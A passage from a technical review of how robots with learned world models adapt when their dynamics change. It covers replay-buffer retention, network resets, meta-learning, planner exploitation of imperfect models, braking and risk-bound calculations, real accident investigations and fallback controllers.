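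After an alarm, CAWM cuts the buffer from about 150,000 transitions to the latest 10,000. New experience pushes out the remaining old transitions within roughly another 10,000 frames. CAWM keeps the policy and all the network's weights and continues to train them.

For the main comparison, Yang trained an agent to make a simulated two-legged walker walk, then made three copies of the agent. One copy continued training on all its data, one discarded old data, and one reset the part of its network that predicts dynamics. The reset is a simplified counterpart of Model-Based RL Context Detection, which starts a new model for each new context. Yang then either doubled gravity, to imitate a heavy load, or halved the force of the motors, to imitate wear. The table gives the average return, or total reward per episode.

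| Change | Frames since the change | Continue training | Reset dynamics network | Discard old data (CAWM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | 0 to 30,000 | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| Gravity doubled | 30,000 to 90,000 | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| Motor gain halved | 0 to 30,000 | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| Motor gain halved | 30,000 to 90,000 | 173 | 440 | 467 |

The agent that continued training never recovered, and at the end of the test about two thirds of its data still came from before the change. Discarding old data worked faster than resetting the network, but the two methods performed about equally by the end. The best method reached only about half of the original return of roughly 900, though a walker with weak motors may not be able to do much better.

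These results come from three random seeds per change, and every run started from the same trained agent. They therefore indicate how much chance matters after the change, but not whether a differently trained agent would respond the same way. In all three arms, the agent was also given the exact time of the change. Yang tested the detector and the deletion together only for doubled gravity, where the agent recovered to the same level.

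The paper is also unclear whether the reset arm kept its old data. It describes the reset as a replacement for deletion, but says the two arms differ only in whether they discard the learned dynamics. If the reset arm kept the old data and still reached 441, old data cannot be the only thing that held back the agent that continued training.

The result reversed when the change was milder. With gravity at 1.5 times normal, the agent that continued training returned to about 900, while CAWM levelled off at about 716, having discarded old data that was mostly still useful.

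### When old data are worth keeping

In *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Skye Thompson and George Konidaris investigated this reversal. Their starting point is a simple estimation problem. Suppose a quantity has changed by M, and the robot has n_old measurements from before the change and n_new from after it, all with noise variance σ². The best estimate is a weighted average of the old mean and the new mean, and the weight on the old mean should be

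β = (σ²/n_new) / (M² + σ²/n_old + σ²/n_new)

A robot's braking distances might vary with a standard deviation of 10 cm, with 1,000 stops recorded before a change and 20 after it. If the true distance has changed by 1 cm, the old average should get 82% of the weight. If it has changed by 20 cm, the old average should get 1%. Old data also become less useful as new data accumulate. After 500 new stops, the old average should get only 15% of the weight, even if the change is 1 cm.

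The experiments used the same walker, with five seeds. One agent trained on all its experience, and another on only its latest 10,000 transitions, or about 20 episodes. A third used a mixed buffer modelled on WMAR, an earlier method that keeps a broader sample of past experience.

| Change to the walker | Keep everything | Keep latest 10,000 | Mixed buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All motors at half gain | 177 | 323 | 387 |
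| One motor disabled | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Gain alternates between normal and half | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

The last row shows the risk of discarding data as a precaution. The agent with the short memory lost about a fifth of its return in a world that never changed. When the gain alternated, that agent did worse because it kept deleting data that would soon be accurate again.

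After a permanent change, keeping only recent data went from harmful to helpful over a narrow range of motor gain. It reduced the return by 154 when the motors retained 60% of their gain, but raised it by 68 when they retained 50%. The table gives a benefit of 146 at 50%. The 68 comes from a second set of runs, which started from separately trained agents, so the size of the benefit depends considerably on the starting agent.

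The second set also included an agent that cleared its buffer once, when the change happened, and kept all data from then on. After the gain was halved, its return was 425, compared with 220 for an agent that never discarded data and 288 for one that kept only recent data. Clearing the buffer once is closer to what CAWM does, and this result is better evidence for the idea than the original three seeds. An agent with a buffer of 10,000 transitions sampled evenly from the whole history scored only 128, so a small buffer alone does not help.

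The benefit of discarding old data also depends on the learning algorithm. With TD-MPC2, another method that plans with a learned model, discarding old data after a motor failed raised the return by only 8 points, which is within the margin of error. TD-MPC2 had much less to recover because it still achieved a return of nearly 800 when it kept all its old data, compared with DreamerV3's 232.

Yang, Thompson and Konidaris also tried to automate the choice between keeping and discarding old data, based on how strongly the joints responded to commands. Their rule discards old data only if the change looks large and the outdated data are consistently older than the accurate data. It chose the better option in 19 of 24 recorded histories. When motor gain was permanently halved, it detected the change in all five runs but made the right choice in only three. The rule also needs the complete recording,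 so a robot could not yet use it while working.

Newer buffers are mostly designed to avoid this choice. *ARROW* (2026) keeps the latest 262,000 observations in one buffer and an equally large random sample of all past experience in another, and trains on both. This protects old skills with a fixed amount of memory. But after a permanent change, the random sample would continue to supply outdated data until new experience diluted it.

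### Resets and loss of plasticity

Loss of plasticity is an argument for resetting the network, even though resetting looks wasteful in CAWM's results. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes this problem, in which training on a sequence of tasks makes a network less able to learn new ones. Removing outdated data would not necessarily fix it, because the problem is in the weights.

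*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta et al., 2025) identifies two ways training can get stuck. A frozen unit has saturated, so its output barely responds to its input, and training no longer changes it. Cloned units compute the same thing and receive the same corrections, so they remain copies of each other. Both problems reduce the network's usable capacity, and ordinary training does not restore it. Remedies include pulling weights back towards their initial values, limiting their size and resetting some of them.

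Qiao, Lyu and Li (2023), in *Mind the Model, Not the Agent*, studied primacy bias, a related problem in which a learner fits its earliest data too closely and then learns poorly from later data. In agents with a world model, they found the bias mainly in the world model. Resetting the world model improved performance, while resetting the agent's other parameters made it worse.

The drawback of a reset is the sharp drop in performance in Yang's first 30,000 frames. *AltNet* (2025) attributes similar drops in other reset methods to letting the untrained network choose actions. Such a drop is a bigger problem for a physical robot than for a simulated walker. A robot could let the old network act while the new one trains, but it would still be planning with outdated dynamics.

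CAWM's tests can't show whether repeated updates degrade a network, because each run included only one change. A robot in service for years might encounter hundreds of changes.

### Retraining a physical car

Most of this evidence comes from simulation. Domberg and Schildbach also retrained a physical robot, a one-tenth-scale model car, in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*. Their DreamerV3 system tracks two prediction errors over the next 15 steps: the average error across all state variables and the error in predicted reward. When either error is unusually large, the system starts retraining, using only transitions collected after that point.

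The system stops once the residuals, the reward and three internal training signals have all settled. One of these three signals is the advantage, which measures how much better the policy's actions turn out than the network predicted. While the advantage is high, the policy is still improving substantially.

| Robot | Change | Steps until behaviour stabilised | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated walker | Gear ratio of one random joint halved | Under 10,000 | 2 minutes |
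| Simulated ANYmal quadruped | Three motors in one leg limited to a third of their speed | 5,000 on average | 4 minutes |
| Real car | Moved from simulation to a real track | About 10,000 | 8 minutes |
| Real car | Socks on the rear wheels | About 10,000 | About 8 minutes |

The walker still tripped occasionally after recovery and earned slightly less reward than before. The quadruped averages cover nine runs, the slowest of which finished retraining 17,000 steps after the damage. They exclude one run in which the signals never settled and the system stopped without recovering. The car drove steadily after eight minutes on the real track but needed about 40,000 steps, or 33 minutes, to match its reward in simulation.

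The socks were the only change to a physical robot that was already working. They reduced the grip of the rear wheels, so the car sometimes spun in corners, and its reward fell by about 20%. The error in the car's turning speed rose sharply, but the residual averaged across variables barely changed. The drop in reward was a much clearer sign, but the spins themselves caused it. After retraining, the car drove a little more slowly and stopped slipping.

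Domberg and Schildbach argue that a learner that kept its old data might have continued to take corners too fast. This is plausible, but they did not test such a learner, so their experiments show that retraining can work on a real car, but not that discarding the old data helped. They also do not try to preserve old skills, so if someone removed the socks, the car would have to learn to drive fast again.

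The recovery times are short partly because the car takes 20 steps per second. The warehouse robot would need 28 hours for 10,000 steps at ten seconds per action. The car also learned by making mistakes and crashed during its first minutes on the real track.

### Preparing for change in advance

An alternative is to do most of the learning before the robot starts work. Developers train the robot under many different dynamics, usually in simulation, so that in service it only has to identify which of them it faces. Rapid Motor Adaptation, a 2021 method for legged robots, infers conditions such as payload, wear and terrain from the robot's recent movements. The walking policy adjusts to these conditions without retraining, so the robot can adapt while it walks.

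Meta-learning prepares the weights themselves. It looks for a starting point θ from which a small update works well under any of the training conditions T:

minimise over θ: Σ L(θ − η ∇L(θ, D_T), D′_T)

The inner part takes one training step of size η on a little data D_T from one condition. The outer loss L then measures how well the updated network predicts other data, D′_T, from the same condition. The starting network needs to be accurate under each condition only after this one step.

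*Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning* (Nagabandi, Finn and Levine, 2018) combines this with a growing library of models. After each step, the method estimates how likely each stored model is to be the right one, based on how well it predicts recent data and how often it has been used. It also estimates this probability for a new model that begins at the meta-learned starting point. It then trains each model on the latest data in proportion to its probability, so a model for normal walking barely changes while a leg is disabled.

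One experiment compared a library of models with a single meta-learned model that was updated continuously. On a simulated six-legged robot whose tasks included walking normally, turning and walking with a disabled leg, the two methods performed within 10% of each other during the first stretch of normal walking. By the last stretch, the single model scored 200% lower because it had overfitted to its most recent experience, while the library method identified normal walking when that task returned.

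The method did not always need separate models. It kept a single model for a simulated runner that trained on gentle slopes and then met steep hills and basins. An ordinary network, trained on the same data without meta-learning, failed on the steep terrain even with continuous updates.

Preparing a model in advance works less well in conditions that its training did not cover. Nagabandi and colleagues trained the runner with one faulty motor at a time and then altered all of its motors at once. A model that always restarted from the meta-learned weights and adapted only to the latest few steps could not move far enough from those weights. The researchers had to let updates accumulate, which is again retraining, but from a much better starting point.

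Models from late 2026 go further but have a similar limit. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) gives a visual world model example transitions in its input and leaves the weights frozen. The model had trained on individual rules in a grid world, and the test combined two rules it had never seen together. Its accuracy rose from 31.6% with no examples to 69.3% with 256. In a different task, with two force strengths that were not in its training, accuracy rose only from 11.7% to 32.9%. With an entirely new rule, a gate that blocks sideways movement, overall accuracy improved, but the model got worse at predicting the moves the gate should stop, often predicting that the agent would pass through. The warehouse robot's new safety lock is a change of this kind, and a model that made the same error would keep planning to drive with the platform raised.

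Two other systems also adapt without changing their weights. *ε-WM* infers changes in payload, friction or motor strength from recent transitions, using a fast timescale for brief disturbances such as a bump and a slow one for lasting changes such as a new payload. *RoboAda* (2026) keeps a list of possible robot bodies, including the undamaged one, and updates the probability of each. It needs no data from the changed robot in advance. But if no body on the list resembles the damaged robot, even the most probable one will be a poor match.

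Some methods make small updates to a model instead of freezing its weights or retraining it fully. *AdaJEPA* (2026) takes one training step after each real transition and then plans again, which recovered much of the performance lost after changes in appearance and in dynamics. The paper concludes that world models should keep training after deployment. The results with the six-legged robot suggest that this is risky, because a single model that keeps fitting its latest data can lose what it learned earlier. *Sandwich-Residuals* (2026) reduces that risk by training only small modules at the predictor's input and output. The original network is unchanged, so the robot could in principle remove the modules if the old conditions returned.

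### When the model needs no update

Updating the model can also be the wrong response to a failed prediction. Mesbah and Wu divide changes into cases where the robot can reuse its model directly, cases where it should adapt the model, and cases where it should learn something new. A move to another room with the same rules of motion belongs to the first case, yet their models' errors rose there when the input was global position. Retraining would reduce those errors but would have to be repeated after each move, while an input such as the distance to nearby obstacles would avoid most of them.

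The model can also be out of date without affecting the current decision. In *Physical Experience Builds Continual Spatial World Models*, Sun (2026) simulated a ball rolling through a circular maze whose gates open and close between visits. In the main test, one gate's state matched that of the next gate along the route 90% of the time. After 64 visits, a model that learned this relation predicted the next gate's state with 89.8% accuracy and did equally well at a gate left out of its training.

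Sun then compared this predictive model with one that revised its map only when it detected a changed gate. In 15 trials where a change made the planned route impossible, the predictive model cut the average time from 42.3 to 34.7 seconds. In 15 others where a gate changed but the planned route was still the right one, the times were identical.

Memory helped only because past changes predicted later ones. When the gates changed at random, accuracy stayed at about 50% no matter how many visits the model stored. The maze was a simple case because the program always detected the gates correctly and already had the right equations for the ball's motion.

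Sometimes the problem is the policy rather than the world model. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) trained DreamerV3 on four small grid-world tasks in a row and kept all the data. By the end, the agent had largely lost its skill at the second task, scoring between 0.25 and 0.51 when a pass was 0.6. But its world model still distinguished success from failure in that task as well as it had when the task was new.

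Nijjer then froze the world model and retrained only the policy, using experience generated by the model. In all three runs, ordinary reinforcement learning failed to restore the skill, but imitating the best quarter of the generated attempts restored it without any new steps in the environment. A robot that searches for a new plan at every step, as in the design by Pinon and colleagues, has no stored policy that could lose a skill in this way.

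The four tasks did not contradict each other, so the old data never became outdated. After a change in dynamics, a policy trained with the same imagined practice could learn habits that no longer work. Keeping the data was also essential. When Nijjer trained on two tasks without stored experience, the score on the first fell from 0.96 to between 0 and 0.27.

A world model may not have to be very accurate to help a robot retain old skills that still apply. *Dream to Remember* (2026) uses a frozen, general-purpose world model that was not trained on the robot's tasks. The model was too inaccurate for learning a new task but good enough for rehearsing old ones, because the policy already had those skills and only needed to keep them.

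## How an outdated model causes physical harm

When Domberg and Schildbach put socks on the rear wheels of their model car, the clearest sign of the change was that the car spun in corners. The car was small, so a spin did little damage. With a 300 kg warehouse robot, the first sign that the model is wrong may be a collision with a rack or a person.

### A braking example

Friction can slow a robot of mass m with a force of at most μmg, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is 9.81 m/s². A robot moving at speed v has kinetic energy ½mv², and it stops once friction has absorbed all of it. Setting the energy equal to force times distance gives the shortest stopping distance:

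d = v² / (2μg)

At 2 m/s, the robot needs 0.29 m to stop on a dry floor (friction coefficient μ = 0.7) and 1.02 m on a wet one (μ = 0.2). If its model assumes a dry floor and the planner adds a half-metre margin, the robot starts braking 0.79 m from a rack. If the floor is wet, it hits the rack at 0.95 m/s. At that speed, a 300 kg robot has about as much kinetic energy as a 14 kg box that has fallen one metre.

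The last point where the robot could have braked in time was 1.02 m from the rack, 23 cm before it applied the brakes. It had no evidence that the floor had changed until it braked. CUSUM needs about five attempts to detect even a large fall in the gripper's success rate, but here the first attempt caused the accident. Even a sensor that measured the floor's poor grip within a millisecond would not have prevented it, because the robot was already braking as hard as the floor allowed.

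Slower or gentler driving can hide the change. With the same margin, a robot braking from 1.6 m/s stops 3 cm from the rack. If it normally slows at 1.5 m/s², it needs a friction coefficient of only about 0.15, so its routine stops are the same length on both floors and no detector can find a difference in those data. The model can predict thousands of routine stops correctly and then be wrong at the first emergency stop.

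### Why planners favour optimistic errors

A planner that minimises time leaves no more room than its model requires. If the robot must stop at least half a metre from a rack, the fastest plan stops it exactly half a metre away, since braking earlier takes longer. If the robot's stopping distance then increases without the model being updated, the robot will end up closer to the rack than the rule allows.

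Comparing more plans also tends to make the planner overrate the one it chooses. Suppose 20 routes all take 60 seconds, but the model's predictions have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5 seconds. The route that looks fastest will have a predicted time of about 51 seconds on average. With 1,000 routes that also take 60 seconds, the figure falls to about 44 seconds, because a longer list tends to contain larger errors and the planner picks the route whose time is most underestimated.

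Model exploitation occurs when a planner chooses actions that look good only because its model is wrong. *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019) describes planning as effectively an adversarial attack on the agent's own model. In its example, a planner used a learned model to optimise the valve settings of a simulated chemical reactor. The plan changed the settings abruptly, and the reactor behaved very differently from the prediction. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021), systems in which two moving bodies touch were especially prone to exploitation. The planner found a sequence of actions that avoided a collision in the model but not in the real system. Comparing two models' average prediction errors also did not show which was better for planning.

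*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that small improvements to a model cannot eliminate the problem. It calls a model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. When a robot can vary its policy continuously, every imperfect model is exploitable unless its scores put all policies in the same order as their real scores or are all equal. This holds even if the robot considers only nearly optimal policies.

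The same paper calculates how far ahead a robot can plan before the disagreement may become large. Let e be the largest total variation error at any state and action, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. To guarantee that the model and reality never prefer opposite policies by more than 1 each, the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), can be at most

1 + 1/√e

An error of one percentage point allows a horizon of 11 steps, but a horizon of 100 steps requires an error of about one in 10,000. The theorem shows that at least one pair of policies is ranked wrongly, but not that a planner will choose the worse one.

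In practice, planners may exploit the model only mildly. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual rewards on a simulated swinging task, probably because it planned over a short horizon and replanned at every step. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), all planners overestimated their reward by similar amounts, about 2.1 with a ten-step horizon and 2.5 with a thirty-step horizon. A planner that relied only on the model's gradients overestimated the most at the two longer horizons tested, but one that combined gradients with random sampling showed no sign of exploiting the model more than sampling alone.

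*Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (Jing and Boularias, 2025) gives indirect evidence that planners drift towards states that their training data doesn't cover. Penalising plans whose predicted states looked unlike that data cut the final distance from the goal shape from 9.2 to 5.4 in a simulated cloth-moving task. The improvement was much smaller for a pile of granules, and each result averages only five scenes. Such a penalty would not help on a wet floor that looks dry, because the robot has plenty of data on dry-looking floors.

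### What a safety guarantee covers

The calculation that a robot can start braking 0.79 m from a rack and stop half a metre short of it assumes a floor with μ = 0.7, so it no longer applies once a spill makes the floor more slippery. Probabilistic guarantees have the same limit. A planner may prove that a route has at most a 0.1% chance of a collision, but the proof relies on the model's transition probabilities, and the bound may not hold if those are outdated.

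If we know how wrong those probabilities can be, we can work out how much the real risk may differ. Imagine a predicted robot and a real one that start in the same state and follow the same policy. Suppose the model's total variation error is at most e at every step. While the two robots are in the same state, we can pair up their random outcomes so that both move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − e. As in Lobel and Parr's bound, they therefore stay together for H steps with probability at least (1 − e)ᴴ, and as long as they do, either both break the safety rule or neither does. The real and predicted chances of a violation can therefore differ by at most

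1 − (1 − e)ᴴ ≤ H·e

| Error per step, e | Steps, H | Simple bound, H·e | Tighter bound, 1 − (1 − e)ᴴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 0.001 | 100 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 0.01 | 20 | 20% | 18.2% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100% | 63.4% |

If the model's error is one percentage point at each of 20 steps, a route with a predicted accident risk of 0.1% could have a real risk as high as 18.3%. The risk is this high only if all the misplaced probability leads to accidents, for example if the model predicts that every drive arrives safely but one in 100 ends in a collision. The real increase is usually smaller, because many wrong predictions concern harmless outcomes such as a late arrival, which total variation distance counts the same as an injury.

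Testing can rarely show that e is small enough for a strong guarantee. To keep the added risk below 0.1% over 100 steps, e must be below 0.00001. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. At ten seconds each, those trials would take about 35 days and cover only one action in one state.

The bound also depends on e, the worst error at any state and action the robot might use. The emergency stop on a wet floor makes e equal to 1, because the model predicts a safe stop with certainty but the robot actually collides. A more precise version of the bound adds up the expected errors along the predicted route. If the robot expects to make such a stop once every 500 steps and the model is correct everywhere else, 100 steps add at most 20 percentage points to the risk.

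### Harm before the alarm

The expected harm before a detector responds is roughly the expected harm the fault adds per attempt, multiplied by the detection delay in attempts. Suppose one gripper slip in 50 breaks a box. The table uses the CUSUM delays for a false alarm rate of 0.001 and counts only the breakages caused by the fault.

| Success rate falls from 90% to | Extra broken boxes per attempt | Attempts to detect | Extra broken boxes before the alarm |
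|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.014 | 5 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.008 | 14 | 0.11 |
| 80% | 0.002 | 156 | 0.31 |

A small fault can do more damage than a large one before the alarm goes off, just as it can waste more steps. This is a reason to watch for small changes even when they would not alter the best plan.

The damage also depends on how many robots there are and whether they share records. Suppose a new coating makes boxes harder to grip, and success rates fall to 80% across a fleet of 20 robots. If each robot relies only on its own records, the fleet breaks about six extra boxes before all the alarms have sounded. If the robots pool their records, the fleet needs 156 attempts in total to trigger an alarm and breaks about 0.3 extra boxes.

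For severe accidents, it is more useful to count failures than attempts. If an alarm requires k failures and each causes harm with probability q, the chance of harm before the alarm is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

Four slips in a row trigger the CUSUM alarm, so with q = 0.02 the chance of breaking a box by then is about 8%. For the robot on the wet floor, q = 1, so even a detector that responds to a single failure allows one collision.

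### Replanning with the same wrong model

A robot that replans often can correct for some errors, because each new plan starts from where the robot actually is. In *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how far this helps when the dynamics change. In their simulation, a round pusher moves a T-shaped block across a table, and a task succeeds if the block covers more than 95% of the goal area. They trained ten models on a table where the block stops almost as soon as the pusher does, then made the table more slippery without retraining the models.

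The experiment compared replanning at every step with replanning when an error signal fired, or after six steps if it had not. The signal measures how far the observed positions are from those the current plan predicted. As a reference, another planner used the simulator itself as its model, so its predictions were exact. The table gives the number of successes in 64 tasks, averaged over the ten learned models.

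| Distance the block slides after release (pixels) | Exact model, replanning every step | Learned model, replanning every step | Learned model, replanning on the error signal | Steps on which the signal fired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 (as in training) | 60 | 33.7 | 18.0 | 10% |
| 7.9 | 55 | 23.0 | 18.5 | 21% |
| 13.7 | 56 | 11.3 | 11.3 | 30% |
| 22.3 | 45 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 45% |
| 28.7 | 44 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 56% |
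| 38.0 | 32 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 65% |
| 86.3 | 3 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 87% |

In the mildest case, the block slid only about three pixels farther on a table 512 pixels wide, yet the learned model succeeded on a third fewer tasks. Larger changes triggered the error signal more often, but the extra replanning did not recover the lost successes because each new plan started from the correct position but repeated the same wrong prediction of how the block would move. The exact model still succeeded on at least 44 tasks in the four mildest changes, so most of the loss in those cases came from the learned model. On the most slippery tables, the planner often failed even with exact predictions, because its candidate pushes and short horizon suited a block that stops when released.

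Before the dynamics changed, much of the benefit of frequent replanning came from the additional search. The planner with the learned model succeeded on 33.7 tasks when it replanned at every step and on 16.8 when it replanned every four steps. The planner with exact predictions also did worse when it replanned less often, dropping from 60 tasks to 42, although it had almost no prediction errors to correct. When the learned-model planner replanned every four steps but searched more thoroughly each time, it succeeded on 34.2 tasks.

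Zhang and colleagues do not call the error signal a change detector, since they did not measure its delay or false alarm rate. It fired on 10% of steps even without a change. The goals also differed between tables, so the rows cannot be compared exactly. A failed task in this simulation means only that the block missed its target, so the study shows how an outdated model ruins plans but does not measure physical danger.

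The braking example shows how replanning can fail dangerously. Suppose the robot replans continuously as it skids towards the rack, using its true position and speed but still assuming a dry floor. Every new plan predicts that the robot will stop before the rack, until it is 9 cm away and moving at 1.1 m/s.

A robot can sometimes work around a wrong model without correcting it. *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees* (2020) introduces CMAX, which records the state-action pairs where the model was wrong and favours plans that avoid them. However, CMAX can record an error only after the robot has experienced it. This is acceptable when an aisle turns out to be blocked, but not when the model is wrong about an emergency stop beside a person, because the first error could injure them.

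### Accidents that investigators have examined

Investigators have documented several accidents in which physical conditions differed from what a model or map assumed. They did not attribute any of these accidents to a transition model that a robot learned from its own trials, so each case only partly matches the problem.

The closest match is a train collision in Chicago on 16 November 2023, described in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Chicago Transit Authority Yellow Line Train Collision with Snow Removal Machine* (2025). By the transit authority's design formula, a train should stop within 1,780 feet in ideal conditions. The automatic control system ordered a train travelling at 54 mph to stop when it was about 2,150 feet from a snow removal machine on the track. The operator braked within about a second, but crushed leaves had made the rails slippery and the wheels slid.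 The train hit the machine at about 23 mph, critically injuring three people.

The train's average deceleration was about two thirds of what it needed to stop within 1,780 feet, and this shortfall used up the whole margin. On two earlier trips that morning, under similar conditions, the train had slowed in stages, from 55 to 35 mph and then to 15 mph, and stopped normally. Like the robot's gentle stops, this routine braking did not reveal how slippery the surface was.

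The train's detection system worked correctly, so this was not a perception fault. The design distance applied only to ideal rails. Because leaves fall every autumn, the calculation had left out a foreseeable condition rather than simply gone out of date. The NTSB also blamed the abrupt stop command and the transit authority's earlier decision to disable a feature that automatically applied extra brakes during a slide.

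On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. According to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*, a ground crew had scanned the area for obstacles at 6:58 and found none. Workers raised the crane between 7:30 and 8:00, and the next scan was not due until about midday. The first drone hit the crane at 9:49. The second left the delivery centre at 9:56 and hit it at 9:58, according to the investigation record republished by NTSB Reports (2025). Nobody was hurt, but a battery caught fire.

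This is a clear case of an outdated obstacle record. Nothing in the investigation record suggests that the drones responded differently to their controls. The second collision also shows how a fleet can repeat an accident when the next robot's plan doesn't take the first into account. Amazon told CNN that its own review had found no problem with the drones or their supporting technology, DroneDJ reports, and the company added inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes. The investigation record doesn't explain why the drones failed to avoid the crane on their own, so a perception fault may also have contributed.

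In April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi reached a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going, according to Waymo's recall filing (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). It failed to respond correctly to a change it had detected. The filing gives no technical cause. The car may have predicted that it could cross, or it may have lacked a rule requiring it to stop. As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted where and when its 3,791 vehicles could drive, using weather controls and map changes.

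The October 2016 crash of the European Mars lander Schiaparelli involved a parachute model that was wrong from the start, rather than one made outdated by a change in the atmosphere or the parachute. The immediate cause was a wrong estimate of the lander's own state. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017) explains that the lander rotated faster than expected after its parachute opened, exceeding the range of a sensor. The resulting error led the onboard computer to calculate that the lander was below ground. The computer released the parachute at an altitude of about 3.7 km, and the lander hit the surface at an estimated 540 km/h. One root cause, according to Astronomy Now's *Probe into crash of ESA lander recommends more checks*, was parachute modelling that had led designers to expect much gentler motion.

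A pure perception fault caused two Amazon drones to crash during tests in Oregon in December 2024. DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) reports that their lidar sensors misread rain as the ground, and the drones shut down their propellers more than 200 feet up. Stopping the propellers would have been correct if the drones had landed, so a better model of their dynamics would not have prevented the crashes.

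## Acting safely while the model is in doubt

The drones that crashed in Oregon had cut power to their propellers, which is safe on the ground but not in the air. Any robot whose predictions have just failed has a similar problem, because which action is safe depends on conditions it is no longer sure about. It still has to act until it has a new model it can trust, and collecting the data for one can take minutes or days.

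### Stopping

A machine can stop by cutting power to its motors at once, by braking under power and then cutting it, or by braking and keeping the power on to hold its position. A robot holding a glass box should probably keep the power on, since a gripper without power may drop the box.

Stopping can also create a hazard. A robot that halts in front of a fire exit blocks it, and on a slippery surface braking itself may be dangerous, as in the Chicago train collision.

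If every alarm stops the robot, false alarms can lead to a lot of lost working time. With a false alarm rate of 0.001 per lift and ten seconds per lift, a robot that lifts continuously could have one every 2.8 hours. If a technician takes 20 minutes to arrive, the robot is idle about 11% of the time. A stricter threshold would make these stops much rarer and would delay the alarm for a large fault by only a few lifts.

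How a robot should respond also depends on whether anyone can come to help. Domberg and Schildbach compare an inspection robot in a factory with a rover on another planet. After a joint fault, the inspection robot may only need to move well enough to reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic, since further experiments could worsen the damage. Nobody will come for the rover, so it has to keep adapting even at the risk of more strain.

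### Switching to a simpler controller

A robot that has to keep moving can hand control to a simpler program that engineers have verified in advance for a wide range of conditions. Control engineers call this a Simplex architecture. The simpler program might drive the warehouse robot at 0.3 m/s. Even with a friction coefficient of 0.1, half that of the wet floor in the braking example, the robot would stop within 5 cm.

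The switch has to happen while the simple program can still prevent an accident. At 2 m/s on that floor, the robot needs just over two metres to stop, so switching one metre from a rack is too late. The switching rule therefore has to use the pessimistic friction value, so the robot can drive fast only where it has plenty of room.

An unverified fallback can cause an accident. *LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) compared several safety programs on a simulated drone that had to fly between obstacles in changing wind. Three of the programs adapted to the wind but sometimes found no command that met all their safety conditions. The software then sent the drone the original command, which headed straight for the goal and ignored obstacles. This happened before all 21 collisions in those programs' 78 flights.

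The change may also disable the fallback. A program verified for any friction above 0.1 still assumes that both wheels turn, so it offers no protection if one seizes.

### Planning for the worst case

The robot can instead keep its planner and make the model more pessimistic. Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the robot knows the current transition probabilities and that these change at a limited rate, L per step. They measure change by the Wasserstein distance W, which counts how much probability moves between outcomes and how far apart those outcomes are. The planner treats the environment as an opponent that makes the worst change the limit allows. For an action t steps ahead, it plans with

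p_worst = (1 − λ) p_now + λ p_bad, where λ = L t / W(p_bad, p_now)

Here p_bad puts all the probability on the worst next state, and λ cannot exceed 1.

Suppose the gripper succeeds 90% of the time and this rate can fall by at most two percentage points per step. If "held" and "not held" are one unit apart, W is 0.9, and the worst-case success rate t steps ahead is 0.9 − 0.02t. The planner assumes 50% success for a lift 20 steps ahead and still uses the gripper, but for a lift 33 steps ahead it assumes 24% and plans to fetch a person.

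Lecarpentier and Rachelson's algorithm, Risk-Averse Tree Search (RATS), plans by alternating between the robot's best action and the environment's worst response. They tested it on a grid where an agent starts between two goals, with holes beside the paths. With an ordinary planner, the agent always headed for the nearer goal, on the right. With RATS it headed left, because the route to the right would be riskier if the ground became slippery. RATS did better when the right-hand path deteriorated and worse when the left-hand one did. Its worst 5% of runs scored higher on average than the worst 5% from a planner that was given every future change in advance but maximised the average reward, in all three settings for which they report this measure.

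Neither assumption fits a robot that has just observed something unexpected. An oil spill can lower the success rate by 70 percentage points between two lifts, and the robot no longer knows the current probabilities. It could count t from the last time it verified its model, so that it becomes steadily more cautious until the next test. The computation is also heavy, since looking just three steps ahead in the 420-state warehouse can involve almost 700 billion end points by the published formula.

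Caution need not slow a robot much if the worst case is mild. In the braking example, the half-metre margin would also be enough on a wet floor if the robot drove at no more than 1.66 m/s, 17% below its usual speed.

### Caution only where the robot has not relearned

*Act as You Learn* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the agent is told that the environment has changed but not how. Its planner, ADA-MCTS, trains a new neural network model on data from after the change. The model estimates how random the environment is and how uncertain its own predictions are because of limited data. When the planner simulates an action, it compares both estimates with those of the old model. If the new model is not much more uncertain, the planner draws the next state from it. Otherwise, the planner uses the worst next state that it considers reachable under the old model.

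Luo and colleagues tested ADA-MCTS on three grids where a move went in the intended direction with probability 0.7 before the change. The table gives average discounted rewards after the change.

| Grid and new probability | Ordinary planner, old model | RATS, old model | ADA-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff Walking, 0.4 | −0.52 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Cliff Walking, 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
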